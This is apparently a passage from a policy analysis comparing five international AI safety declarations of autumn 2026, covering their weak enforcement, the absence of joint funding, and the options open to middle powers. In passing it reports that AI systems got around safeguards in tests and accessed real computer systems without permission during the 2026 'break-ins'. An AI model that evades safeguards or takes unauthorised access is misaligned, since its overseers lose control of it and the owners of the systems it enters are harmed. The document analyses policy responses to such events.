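After the break-ins became public, leaders began to talk about safety again. The five texts of that autumn ask for very different things.

| Text | Who joined | Main content | Joint money | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 ministerial statement, 2 September | G20 ministers, including those of the United States and China | National policies that promote innovation | None | None |
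| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Testing before release, shared incident reports, and a possible international institution | None | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump and six American technology companies | Internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards | None reported | Voluntary, though the White House is considering legal force |
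| Paris call, 9 November | Nine governments and at least nine companies | Common methods of testing, incident warnings and shutdown mechanisms | None | Left to national authorities |
| AI supply-chain accord, reported 15 November | The United States and eight partners | Protection of AI technology and supplies from risks involving China | None reported | None reported |

#### The G20 statement

The United States hosted the G20 in 2026, and the ministers' statement clearly reflects its priorities. The G20 (2026) ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies and to improve national competitiveness. They also said new regulation should deal only with problems that existing rules cannot address. The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a passage about using AI to compare test data and avoid duplicate testing in international trade.

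In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". It was easier to reach because each government kept the right to do as it liked. The ministers also affirmed that consumers would decide through competition which AI models best met their needs. Competition may work for the quality of a chatbot, but a customer has no reason to consider the harm a model might do to a stranger in another country.

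The ministers did agree to encourage spending on research. But the accompanying G20 principles describe foundational research as a way to attract private investment and support local innovation, and do not mention a shared safety budget. For supporters of joint work, the most useful sentence is the one in which the ministers encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI". The United States and China both accepted this, so comparing ways of testing models may be one of the few kinds of safety work that neither would reject on principle.

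#### The Call for Control

Nineteen days later, the leaders of Norway and Finland headed a statement that expressed much more concern. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the European Commission. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained access to real computer systems without permission.

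Several G20 members signed this call for common standards within three weeks of endorsing national sovereignty. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because frontier AI may well be one of the problems that existing rules cannot address. But governments that can endorse both so quickly have not committed themselves to much in either text.

The Call's wording supports this reading. The leaders asked companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but a test is mandatory only if somebody has the power to require it. Most signatories lead governments that could propose a law requiring these tests, but they did not promise to do so. They asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. They also wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, but nobody offered money to pay for it.

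By the next day 21 countries had joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The absence of the United States and China matters most, because they host nearly all the leading developers.

#### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers more of those developers. It is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

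Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This summary is harsh, since an external auditor is not part of the company. But a company can ignore an auditor's warning if nobody has the power to act on it, and can leave a voluntary agreement when compliance becomes expensive.

The accord could become the most important of the five texts if the White House makes it law, which Open Magazine reports it is considering. The US government already has authority over the companies, so it would not need a treaty. Other countries would gain some protection without paying for it or having any say in the rules.

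#### The Paris call

Governments and companies both signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) in Paris. The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and five other companies. They agreed to develop common ways of evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public collection of testing tools and results.

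The developers also promised ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This improves on rules that apply only when a product goes on sale, because most of the break-ins of 2026 involved models in tests or inside companies. The governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

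Other promises have large gaps. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that already allows some evaluation may not have to change anything. The signatories agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing reports of serious incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, since national authorities would have to enforce any standards and the call gives them no new powers.

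Support for the call was still changing as governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results. This is a small gain for people who want promises checked, although neither version explains how verification would work.

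Google, Meta and xAI, which signed the accord in Washington, are on neither list. Nor are the American and Chinese governments.

#### The supply-chain accord

The nine-government accord has the least to do with safety in the sense used here. The United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The accord follows Pax Silica, another American-led effort, which Chatham House describes as a coalition based on economic advantage and secure supplies rather than shared democratic values.

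These arrangements show that Washington cooperates with other countries when it expects this to strengthen its own side. In principle, the same partners could use their control over chips to demand safety tests, as Belfield proposed, but a coalition designed to exclude China would push China to make its own chips.

#### Britain's proposal

Britain wants a wider agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped to broker a global deal on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for such a deal than a group of willing countries, but also makes agreement harder. The 2026 statement shows how little on safety the members would accept together. Burnham could probably get agreement on testing methods more easily than on inspections.

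### Why none of the texts brings joint money

The closest thing to a new shared fund is a proposal that followed the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where representatives of 170 countries met in Geneva in July 2026. Two of the people who led the talks on safety later asked for a trust fund like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, explains that the money would help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups attend the discussions. It would not fund research on how to make AI safe.

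Even this would have some value, because a government that cannot afford to send experts is likely to distrust rules that others write, and may not apply them. But a travel and participation budget is much smaller than the sums that Jones's model would justify. Finlay also wants the UN's scientific panel to have a formal way to inform the negotiators before they meet again in May 2027.

The lack of money does not prove that governments would refuse to pay. Declarations rarely contain budgets, and research agencies set up the Alignment Project without waiting for a summit. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 did not have a working Multilateral Fund until 1991. However, they had already accepted specific limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and knew the fund was meant to help countries meet them, whereas the AI texts contain neither limits nor a budget.

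Cost is unlikely to be the main reason. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, and about 3% of that would double the Alignment Project's funding. Ministers may find it easier to defend spending on a national institute or on European regulation, which they control, than on research that everyone can use. The theory of free riding predicts this, but rivalry over who would run the fund could produce the same result.

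### Can middle powers act alone?

Middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan, have scientists, money and large markets but host few of the leading AI developers. In an analysis written before the autumn agreements, Chatham House argued that fear of losing access to frontier technology had made these countries less willing to regulate strictly, and that many poorer countries had also put access first. It doubted that binding international coordination was possible under current conditions.

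The American order to Anthropic in June showed that the fear was reasonable. A foreign hospital or bank that depends on an American model can lose access to it because of a decision in Washington, whatever its own government has done. Yet at least 24 countries went on to sign the Call for Control, the Paris call or both. Dependence evidently does not stop governments from asking for safety, though it may explain why they worded their requests so politely.

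Without the United States and China, other governments can certainly develop tests, translate them, compare results and publish them. The Paris call's public collection of tools does not require American or Chinese permission, and it would be useful even to countries that never sign. These governments could also pay for alignment research, although the researchers might lack access to the newest models.

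Setting conditions for selling AI is harder but possible. The economies of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia are together roughly as large as America's. If all of them required the same independent test, few companies would want to give up so many customers to avoid it, though they could much more easily ignore a single country. Chatham House notes that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules, though many people expected them to. The EU would therefore probably have to negotiate a common test with its partners instead of waiting for them to adopt its law.

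The United States could retaliate. Kraus describes American lobbying against the AI Act and Trump's plans to use tariffs against foreign digital rules. A test that applied equally to American, Chinese and European models would be easier to justify, but it might not prevent a trade dispute. Middle powers that depend on America for defence would also have to consider how much they were willing to risk.

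Conditions of sale would miss some of the most serious dangers. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and several of the systems in the 2026 break-ins were not products. They also do not stop someone from downloading an open-weight model. For these cases, the United States and China have to act, or at least allow others to check what their companies do.

Chatham House thinks that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when leaders have more to lose by doing nothing than by cooperating. The events of 2026 partly support this. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, leaders who had said little about AI risk were calling for controls. But the attack, though alarming, did little damage and led to statements rather than binding rules. A crisis large enough to bring about binding rules might do irreversible harm.

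Before then, middle powers could agree on how to classify incidents, draft a common testing law, and decide when governments should meet in an emergency. The leaders who signed the Call for Control want states to convene when models cross certain capability thresholds, but they have not yet said what those thresholds are.
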